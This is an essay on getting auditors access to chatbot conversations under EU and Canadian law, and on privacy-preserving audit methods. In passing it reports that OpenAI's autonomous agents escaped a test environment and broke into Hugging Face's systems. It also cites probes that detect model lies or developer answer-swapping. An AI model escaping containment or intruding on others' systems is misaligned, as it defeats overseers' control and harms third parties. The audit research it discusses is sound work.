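Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data. For anything else, a regulator has to vet the researchers and then make the request for them. Private conversations could only be obtained the second way.

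Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. They must disclose their funding and promise to make their results available to the public free of charge. A university team could therefore qualify, but an auditing firm that sells its services to AI developers probably couldn't.

The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what a company is doing about them. These risks include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, so a study of how a chatbot answers suicidal users should qualify. Researchers don't have to show that a particular user was harmed.

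The application has to describe the data and explain why the project needs them, for what period, and how the researchers will protect them. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base normally decides within 80 working days. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which is in effect an order, and publishes a summary of the project and the conditions of access.

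The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that they can log into but not take data from. The operator must give each researcher a unique identity, limit them to the approved data, log their access, guard against unauthorised copying and provide enough computing power for the project. The company may run the environment itself, but it can't add its own restrictions on how the researchers handle personal data. In New York, by contrast, OpenAI redacted the data itself and gave the publishers files that the judge called unusable.

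A company has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing them would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. Commercial concerns can justify tighter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

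If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and mediation can't force it to change its decision. A disputed application could take nearly eight months even if everyone met the deadlines. Companies can also challenge a request through the Irish appeal system, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson's guide to the Irish process. The regulator can withdraw access if researchers stop meeting the conditions.

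A company cannot object on the ground of users' privacy alone, although it might argue that private chats are confidential information. The regulator has to consider users' rights and interests when it sets the conditions, and it may consult a data protection authority. But users don't take part, and nobody has to represent them. Unlike a Canadian judge, the regulator doesn't have to read any of the data before approving access.

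### ChatGPT comes under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the extra duties apply by January 2027. Until then, researchers can't use Article 40 to get data from OpenAI. If a team applied at the start of January, a decision wouldn't be due until late April.

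ChatGPT appears to be the only standalone chatbot with this status. Google Search and Bing already had it, so researchers can also ask about AI features built into them, such as AI Overviews, the written summaries above Google's search results.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, and OpenAI could similarly argue that the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function.

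Companies must assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may be one of those systems. If regulators disagree, a researcher might get conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up but not those in which a suicidal user simply talked to it. The second group is probably much more useful for an audit of harm.

The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers may request, including what individual users saw, how they engaged with it and how the company moderated it. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) also mentions exposure logs and moderation records. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents would be its replies and the safety flags on an account. The act's list doesn't include private conversations, but it isn't exhaustive.

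### The first applications

The vetted route opened in late October 2025. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, applied in the first week. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Google could answer this with counts, without revealing any individual's searches.

The legal scholar Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) explains that the application failed five of seven conditions. The applicants hadn't adequately shown that they were independent, could keep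 the data secure, or needed all of the data for the period requested. They also had to explain better how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

The fifth failure was more formal. Goanta and Iamnitchi both worked full time at universities, but the documents they gave the regulator to prove it were in the wrong language. They mostly blame their own preparation. They had treated the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from a university's lawyers and security staff. They also accept that data this sensitive should come with strict safeguards.

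By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An EU official said at the time that regulators were getting closer to granting access, according to Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Regulators hadn't approved any applications by mid-September, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, which is notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. There appears to be no report of an approval since then.

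The first-year results were poor, but they don't show how strict the regulators will be. Most applications had no reported outcome, and the regulators were still writing guidance while researchers applied.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

The AI Act lets developers use sensitive data that they otherwise couldn't. For example, a developer can't easily check whether its hiring software unfairly rejects disabled applicants without knowing which applicants are disabled, and the GDPR treats that information as health data.

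Article 10(5) of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider had to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limited reuse of the data and protected them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
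3. Only authorised people had access, under confidentiality duties, and the provider documented that access.
4. No other party received or accessed the data.
5. The provider deleted the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first.
6. Its records explained why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

This version never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, replaced it with a new Article 4a. The Commission had proposed keeping the six conditions but extending the permission to providers of all AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use them in their work. It also proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary".

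The EU's data protection bodies objected to the weaker wording. According to National Law Review, they recommended in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms that the stricter test was kept. The permission did become broader, however, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. This matters for general-purpose chatbots, which usually aren't high-risk systems.

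The GDPR still applies to everything else the developer does with the data. The AI Act leaves it intact apart from Article 4a and one other provision, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

The bias rule is of limited use to an outside auditor. Its fourth condition keeps the data away from other parties, so a developer relying on the rule could check its own system but could not let an independent researcher repeat the check. The fifth condition requires the developer to delete the data once it has fixed the bias. This protects the people in the data, but a later reviewer would have only the developer's account of what it found.

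The rule is also limited to bias rather than harm in general. A developer might use it to test whether a chatbot gives worse advice to users who mention schizophrenia. It would be much harder to use the rule to investigate a chatbot that encourages suicide equally in all users.

### What authorities can demand

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can get a high-risk system's documentation and the data its provider used to train and test it. They can ask for source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so these powers have little practical effect yet.

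Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation under Article 77. If that isn't enough, they can ask for a technical test of the system. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weakened or complicated this oversight and the safeguards on sensitive data.

The Commission's AI Office can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT. If the documents are insufficient, or if the office is investigating a serious risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role.

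None of these provisions mentions users' conversations. Conversations count as training data only if the developer trained on them, and access to a model lets an authority test its responses to new questions but doesn't show its past responses to users. The AI Office might still argue that it needs some conversations to check whether a developer is complying.

The DSA is more promising for that purpose. The Commission can require a designated company to provide the data needed to check compliance. Article 37 also requires such companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data. An auditing firm that couldn't become a vetted researcher could do this work. It would check whether OpenAI had met its duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being, and it might reasonably say it couldn't judge that assessment without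 reading some conversations.

### Would other data be enough?

Both European laws require considering whether less sensitive data could meet the aim. Canada's 2026 law requires a similar test before a judge releases therapy notes.

| | DSA researcher access | AI Act bias rule (2024 conditions) | Canadian therapeutic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | The data are necessary and proportionate, and the researcher justifies asking for anything available elsewhere | Other data could not do the job effectively | The evidence is not available from any other source |
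| Who applies it | A regulator | The developer, which records its reasons | A judge who has read the record |
| Who then sees the data | Vetted researchers | The developer's authorised staff | The accused and his lawyer |

Under the DSA's delegated act, researchers can still request a company's data when the version available elsewhere is unreliable, of poor quality or in an unsuitable format. The word "effectively" in the AI Act makes a similar allowance. Canada's law has no such wording, so the accused man in the earlier example would have a better argument for seeing the psychologist's notes under the European approach.

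The European tests also involve less guessing than the tests for an accused person, who has to say what is in a particular file, usually without having seen it. A researcher can explain why a study needs 1,000 conversations about suicide without knowing what any of them contains.

The researcher gets an easier test than the accused, even though the accused may face prison and a regulator's refusal of a study sends nobody there. The reason is that the accused may know the complainant and will use her notes to attack her account, while a vetted researcher normally has no interest in any one user and has to publish findings that don't expose users. Much of this reason would disappear if the safeguards failed and a researcher could recognise users or copy their chats.

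The AI Act's test has a different weakness because the developer applies it and nobody has to approve the decision beforehand. A developer that finds real health data cheaper or more convenient than the alternatives has an incentive to call the data necessary, and an authority might discover this only much later from the developer's records. By contrast, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells DSA applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough, and the regulator can check their answer.

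### Criticism from both sides

Researchers complain that the DSA route demands too much of them. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, they must request specific data without knowing what platforms collect. The platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Better catalogues could solve much of this problem without revealing anything about users.

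What counts as data is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit the lack of a definition to limit the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets. Such datasets would be enough to answer AlgorithmWatch's question about website visits, but much less useful for finding out whether a chatbot gradually became more encouraging as a user described plans for suicide.

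While the rules were being drafted, companies argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller noted that the same companies regularly sell data. Their objection therefore looks selective, but it may still be valid, because a conversation about suicide is more sensitive than most of what a platform sells to advertisers, and universities can also suffer data breaches.

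Privacy advocates worry that the AI Act lets a company that already holds too much sensitive information find another use for it. According to Mondaq, the data protection bodies supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but said this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. The final law met their main request on necessity but did not give the people the data describes a right to refuse consent.

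So far, the complaint about slow access has more evidence behind it than the complaint about privacy. As of the last available count, regulators had approved no applications, so no vetted researcher could have misused anyone's data. The privacy complaint will become more important once researchers can ask for ChatGPT conversations. Regulators could partly address it without a new law, because the delegated act lets them consult independent experts before they approve a request, and they could ask one to argue on the users' behalf.

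## What an audit can find without reading conversations

Before a Canadian judge releases therapy notes or a European regulator approves a researcher's request, someone has to consider whether other evidence would be enough. A developer has a much stronger case for withholding its users' conversations from auditors if the auditors can learn the same things another way. They can try at least five alternatives.

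| Method | What goes in | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Messages that the auditor or an expert writes | The chatbot's full replies |
| Automated summaries and estimates | Real conversations, which the developer's software reads | Descriptions of groups of conversations, and how common they are |
| Donated conversations | Real conversations from people who agree to share them | The full text |
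| Secure rooms | Real conversations, or data that the developer derives from them | Whatever the room's rules allow |
| Counts with differential privacy | Real conversations, which software sorts into categories | Totals with random noise |

### Simulated users

An auditor can open an account, write what a suicidal teenager might write, and read the full replies without any real user losing privacy. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens from outside in 2026. It found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

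Developers also publish test conversations that others can use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open set of realistic mental health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI noted that most earlier tests focused on emergencies.

Tests like these show what a chatbot can do wrong but not how often it does so in real conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Failures fell by about 61%, close to the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. But OpenAI had chosen the test cases because its models handled them badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For real conversations, it published the percentage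 fall but not the failure rate, so a 65% fall could mean failures went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

### More test queries or a look inside the model

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares three things a tester might ask for: more test queries, more computing power and more access to the model's internals. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audits, and ran every combination of the three resources 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations that produce the answer.

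In the first audit, which measured unfairness, the probe used between four and 100 queries to estimate the gap between a model's average answers for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models for this. The gap can range from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, which the auditor already gets from queries.

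In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's numerical score and hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little.

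The third audit used probes to detect lies by four large language models. The probes scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' hidden layers. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on all 3,000. But probes with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies missing from their training data.

None of these data came from users. The first two audits used artificial data and the third used benchmark transcripts. Goyal and colleagues found that extra data helped most in the fairness audit, but those data were test queries, so the results don't show what an auditor would gain from real chat logs. The study suggests that an auditor who suspects a developer of faking answers should ask for the hidden layers before anyone's conversations. Users' privacy is a fairly weak reason to refuse that request,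 since the auditor writes the queries, although models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

### Harms that build up over time

Simulated users are less useful for auditing a chatbot that remembers people. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that such a chatbot adapts its behaviour to each user, so a test with a new account may miss behaviour that harms a long-term user. In Cha's view, auditors too often assume that they can define harm outside real use, that members of a group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time. Cha's most serious examples include suicides, where the harm may have developed over a long interaction rather than from a single prompt.

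No experiment has tested this argument, so we don't know how many harms simulated audits miss. Simulated users can also have a history with the chatbot. OpenAI has written long test conversations based on real situations, and estimated that its latest models as of October 2025 stayed over 95% reliable in them. An auditor could even keep test accounts running for months. But the auditor would have to guess which histories matter, and would probably leave out of the script whatever they didn't anticipate.

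Cha's argument also poses a problem for auditors who want to read transcripts. It concerns harms that users recognise and report themselves, and two people from the same group may react differently to the same reply. A user who at first enjoys food suggestions from their own culture may later see them as stereotyping, but someone reading the log would see only a list of dishes.

Cha therefore wants users to be able to flag a harmful reply as it happens and, if they choose, explain why it was harmful. This could reveal harms that nobody reading the logs would notice. But Cha warns that much of the work would fall on people from minority groups, who may also have to disclose more about themselves before the chatbot stops misunderstanding them. User reports would also be a poor way to audit responses to suicide, because users who die can't report anything and someone in crisis may welcome a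 reply that a clinician would call dangerous.

### Summaries that a developer's model writes

A developer can have a model read real conversations, and then share with outsiders only information about groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for doing this. A model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software grouped similar conversations and discarded groups that had too few conversations or came from too few accounts. A model then named and described each group, and a final check removed descriptions that still contained private information.

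Clio put artificial conversations in the right category 94% of the time. For some kinds of misuse, a summary is better evidence than the text. Anthropic used Clio, for example, to find a network of automated accounts generating spam, a pattern that nobody would see by reading one conversation at a time.

In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers choose the questions for the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received categories and their sizes without seeing any of the conversations.

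The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Oxford researchers found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time than older ones. Anthropic could not block findings it disliked.

These results do show how people use Claude, but a harm audit would require more than the tool can do well. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) strongly advises against treating the groups as measurements of how often something happens. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault every time, however small. The instructions for naming groups also favour clear descriptions of harm, so legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". The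 94% figure does not apply to a harm audit, because Anthropic had checked accuracy only for the topics of conversations, not for judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

Mistakes are also hard to catch when nobody reads the text. The researchers tested their questions on public conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected a badly phrased prompt had distorted them, and a less obvious distortion might have gone unnoticed.

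Anthropic's staff reviewed every group before sharing it and edited or removed those that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. In the Stanford study, this affected 1.9% of the groups, which held 4.28% of the conversations, or around 10,700. The reason was sensible, since publishing such details could help others do the same, but a safety auditor might want to see exactly those groups.

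An audit can miss rare harms because the tool drops small groups of conversations, or merges them with others, before any human sees them. A harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would appear only two or three times among 250,000, which is too few to keep as a group. If the minimum size were 50, an auditor would need about 5 million conversations to expect 50 cases. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave in 2024, $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, this would cost about $2,400, which a developer could easily afford.

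### How private the summaries are

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's results. They failed to identify any user in two weeks, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare harms.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted, using the supposedly private summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. They also think the Imperial College audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult for the likely reward.

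This experiment weakens any claim that summaries are safe simply because software has removed the identifying details, though no real user's data leaked and it doesn't show that an attack on Anthropic's live system would succeed. De-identified transcripts presumably carry more risk, because they keep far more of what a person wrote. An auditor who gets either should still be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

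### Estimating how often a harm occurs

Anthropic recommends counting with classifiers, which sort each conversation into categories fixed in advance. OpenAI, which also relies on automated detection, estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that these figures, along with its estimate for suicidal planning, may change materially as its methods improve. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would account for a third of a 0.15% estimate.

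The problem is worse for rarer harms. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 in 100,000 conversations. A set of 20 million, the size of the New York sample, would contain about 200 cases. If a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations, it would flag 180 real cases and about 20,000 false ones, so the raw count would be roughly 100 times too high. Someone who read 1,000 of the flagged conversations would find about nine real cases and could correct the estimate. OpenAI's plan to sort the New York chats with classifiers was less affected by this problem because it concerned common uses of ChatGPT.

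An auditor can test how often the classifier misses harmful conversations without using user records, by writing conversations that contain the harm, running them through the classifier and counting how many it flags. Invented conversations may be easier to recognise than real ones, but reading real ones would not reveal the misses either. Flagged conversations exclude them by definition, and there would be only 20 among almost 20 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

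An auditor who finds no cases of a harm can still put an upper limit on how common it is. If the harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So an auditor who checks a random sample of 300,000 conversations and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000. This assumes the check catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 1 in 50,000.

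OpenAI now reports more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users. If each had only one conversation a week, even a rate of 1 harmful conversation in 100,000 would mean at least 10,000 of them every week.

These estimates can rest on very few cases. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which about 0.002%, or about five at most, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. With five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anything from a third of the estimate to more than double it. An auditor could conclude that such requests are rare, but couldn't tell whether they had doubled since the previous month.

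### Donated conversations

Some users agree to share their chats, and an auditor can read these in full, though any friends or relatives they wrote about have not consented. WildChat, the public dataset that the pilot's researchers practised on, contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of a chatbot. Anthropic points out that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. People probably also write less about suicide when they know that strangers will read it.

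Donated chats can overstate or understate how many users have had a harmful conversation. If 1% of users have had one and they are three times as likely as others to donate, about 3% of donors will have had one. If shame makes them a third as likely to donate, the figure will be about 0.3%. An auditor who sees only the donated chats can't tell which has happened.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by recruiting participants. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, paired a study of emotional use with a randomised trial. A trial can show whether a chatbot causes a change in people, which is very hard to learn from logs. But trials are no use for studying the rarest harms. If 1,000 participants each had 30 conversations, a harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would most likely never appear. No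 ethics board would let researchers give suicidal people a chatbot that was expected to make them worse.

### Secure rooms

An auditor could work in a secure room, such as the EU's secure environments for vetted researchers, or at the developer's offices. How much the auditor learns there depends on what the operator allows.

In a study of ChatGPT use, researchers could run only pre-approved queries, and the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University. The study excluded users under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, so it could not have detected a problem that mainly affected teenagers like Adam Raine. The 100-user minimum would also make rare harms hard to study. Suppose the 200 cases in 20 million conversations come from 200 different users, and an auditor wants to compare two age groups on two versions of the chatbot. The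 four resulting groups would average 50 users each, so the system might return nothing.

Developers can restrict on-site investigators as well as access to data. METR investigated after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Goyal and colleagues, METR's three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigation concerned AI agents' behaviour, so users' privacy explains few of these limits.

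A secure room can prevent copying and leaks, but if auditors can read conversations there, a stranger still sees what the user wrote. For an auditor who needs the text, a secure room is probably the best alternative to receiving files, as long as the developer doesn't also control the questions and edit the report.

### Counts with random noise

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. With an ε of 0.5, the maximum factor is about 1.65, so someone who sees a count published this way can learn little about whether a particular user is in it.

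To publish a count this way, a developer can add random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change one person could make to the count, divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If each user can contribute one conversation and ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. If each user can contribute 20 conversations, the scale is 40 and the standard deviation is about 57.

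| True number of harmful conversations | Published count, one conversation per user | Published count, up to 20 per user |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 194 to 206 | 80 to 320 |
| 4 | −2 to 10 | −116 to 124 |

The ranges in the table cover 95% of outcomes. Noise of 2.8 is trivial for a count of 200, but with a count of 4 an auditor couldn't tell whether the harm had doubled or never happened. With 20 conversations per user, even the count of 200 becomes imprecise. A developer could keep the noise small by including only one conversation from each user, but that would leave out the history that matters for Cha's argument.

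OpenAI publishes figures about ChatGPT use, called OpenAI Signals, with this kind of protection. It protects each message, which is a weaker guarantee than protecting each user. If ε were 0.5 per message, the factor for someone who sent 20 messages about an illness could be as high as e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee would give that person almost no protection.

Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests in the latest Signals data, while writing made up 21%, down from 34% in July 2024. Shares this large remain useful even with a little noise. An auditor can use them to measure how often people ask ChatGPT for advice, but not whether the advice was good.

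### Questions that need a reader, and who could check

Without reading anyone's chats, an auditor can find out how a chatbot answers a given message, whether a new version does better on a fixed test, and roughly how many users discuss suicide. The auditor needs the text to find out how a particular conversation went wrong, which is the question in the Raine case.

Someone also has to read conversations to find harms that nobody has defined yet, because a classifier counts only the categories its designers thought of. A tool like Anthropic Insights may turn up an unexpected group of conversations, but the group's label may be exaggerated, and an auditor would have to read some of the conversations to check.

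Some people at OpenAI already read such conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One woman who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. Shutting out auditors would limit how many strangers read these chats, but people at OpenAI would still read some of them.

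Checking a developer's summary also requires someone to read conversations, but only a small sample. The Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers couldn't do this because they saw only the summaries. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of 400 conversations that a developer flagged as harmful and agrees with 300 of the labels. The share of correct labels is then probably between 71% and 79%. Two clinicians should read each conversation separately, because experts often disagree about such labels.

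The reviewer has to draw the sample, since a developer could otherwise leave out the worst conversations. A similar problem arose in the manipulation audit by Goyal and colleagues, where a probe given only the reported answers could not detect that the developer had swapped some of them.

In Europe, the firm that audits ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act could do this work. But OpenAI will be paying that firm, so a regulator might want a second reviewer to repeat the check on a smaller sample. In a lawsuit, a judge could appoint an expert. Any of these reviewers could work in a secure room and report only the number of wrong labels and the kinds of mistake, so the 400 users' conversations would be read but not published.

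## Whether the justification carries over to AI audits

Some questions about a chatbot can be answered only by reading real conversations. The people involved in an audit have quite different roles from those in a sexual assault case, but a developer that refuses to show these conversations to an auditor might argue that its users deserve the same protection as a complainant.

| | Sexual assault trial in Canada | AI audit for harm |
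|---|---|---|
| Who is in the record? | The complainant, and sometimes people she mentions | Many users, and people they mention |
| Who holds it? | A therapist, hospital, school or prosecutor | The developer of the chatbot under examination |
| Who wants it? | The accused, who may know the complainant | An auditor, who normally knows none of the users |
| Who decides? | A judge | Usually the developer, or a regulator for some requests in the EU |
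| What does a wrong refusal cost? | An innocent person may go to prison | A harmful chatbot may stay in use |
| What does wrong access cost? | The complainant loses privacy to the man she accuses, and others may avoid therapy | Users lose some privacy to a stranger, and others may stop confiding |

A developer that withholds conversations from an auditor may avoid a damaging finding about its own product, whereas a therapist usually gains nothing by withholding notes from the accused. This conflict of interest makes the developer the wrong party to enforce a shield like Canada's, even if every reason for that shield applied to chatbot users.

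### Dignity and privacy

Conversations about suicide or illness are as private as much of what is in a therapist's notes, and users seem to agree. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who use ChatGPT, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts and phone calls.

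Each respondent also rated 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the topics of the conversations and who received them, where and for what purpose. They also varied three safeguards: whether anyone had asked for the user's consent or at least told them, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying information.

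The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference. University researchers did no better than insurance companies, and "studying the risks of AI to society" scored about the same as personalised advertising. Only the safeguards affected the rating. Collecting the data without telling users lowered it by about four points, leaving in identifying information by two, and not anonymising the chats by a little over one.

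This is discouraging for auditors, who might expect some credit for their good intentions. But no scenario described an auditor checking whether a chatbot had hurt people, and someone reading 30 similar paragraphs may stop noticing the details. The safeguards also had small effects, and with all three in place the estimated rating was still only about 41. The survey is good evidence that users dislike sharing in general, but it doesn't show which safeguards would make them comfortable.

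Disclosure probably harms a user less than it harms a complainant. The *Mills* majority worried that disclosure would undermine a complainant's therapy, and a complainant knows when her records are disclosed. A user whose anonymous chat an auditor reads will probably never find out. A developer could answer that people can lose control over intimate facts without knowing it, and that this control is what the Supreme Court of Canada meant by dignity in *Sherman Estate*. That answer seems right, but it supports removing identifiers and limiting the number of readers, not a complete refusal, since Canadian law lets a judge read even a therapy file when the accused shows enough reason.

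### Stereotypes about users

The sexual history rule exists largely because jurors used to judge women by their sexual experience. An auditor is judging the chatbot, so has less reason to form any view of the user. But stereotypes can still affect the result. A reviewer might excuse a dangerous reply because the user had a psychiatric diagnosis or had got around the chatbot's safeguards, much as OpenAI pointed to Adam Raine's breaches of its rules. The labelling instructions can prevent much of this by requiring reviewers to judge each reply by what the chatbot could have known about the user at that point.

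Karen Busby's concern about people with heavily documented lives carries over more directly. In a random sample of conversations, someone with 500 conversations will appear on average 50 times as often as someone with 10. The heaviest users may include many people who are isolated or can't afford a therapist. An auditor can reduce these users' exposure by picking users at random and reading one conversation from each, then weighting the results to estimate how common harmful conversations are overall.

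Equality is also a reason to let auditors in, since withholding all teenagers' chats would hide the problems that mainly affect them.

### Would people stop confiding?

The Canadian ombudsperson's survey gave some evidence that fear of disclosure keeps survivors from counselling. There is less evidence about chatbots. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compared the privacy policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), he argues that users who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses, while others reveal too much because they wrongly think their chats are private.

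Respondents to the survey by Tran and colleagues tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, but 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and about 27% had used it for mental health support. This suggests that privacy worries deter people only weakly. However, the survey included only people who used ChatGPT at least monthly, so it missed anyone whose worries had kept them away altogether.

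A bigger difference is that Parliament could assume that counselling generally helps survivors, and that society loses something when they avoid it. Nobody can assume the same about a chatbot's advice on suicide, because an audit might show that it harms some users. If it does, keeping people away from it is partly a benefit.

A teenager who has nobody else to tell may be better off confiding in a mediocre chatbot than staying silent, so developers and auditors should avoid frightening users unnecessarily. But employees and contractors already read some chats, so adding a few independent readers who never learn the users' names would probably deter few more people from confiding in a chatbot.

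### Notes about an event, or the event itself

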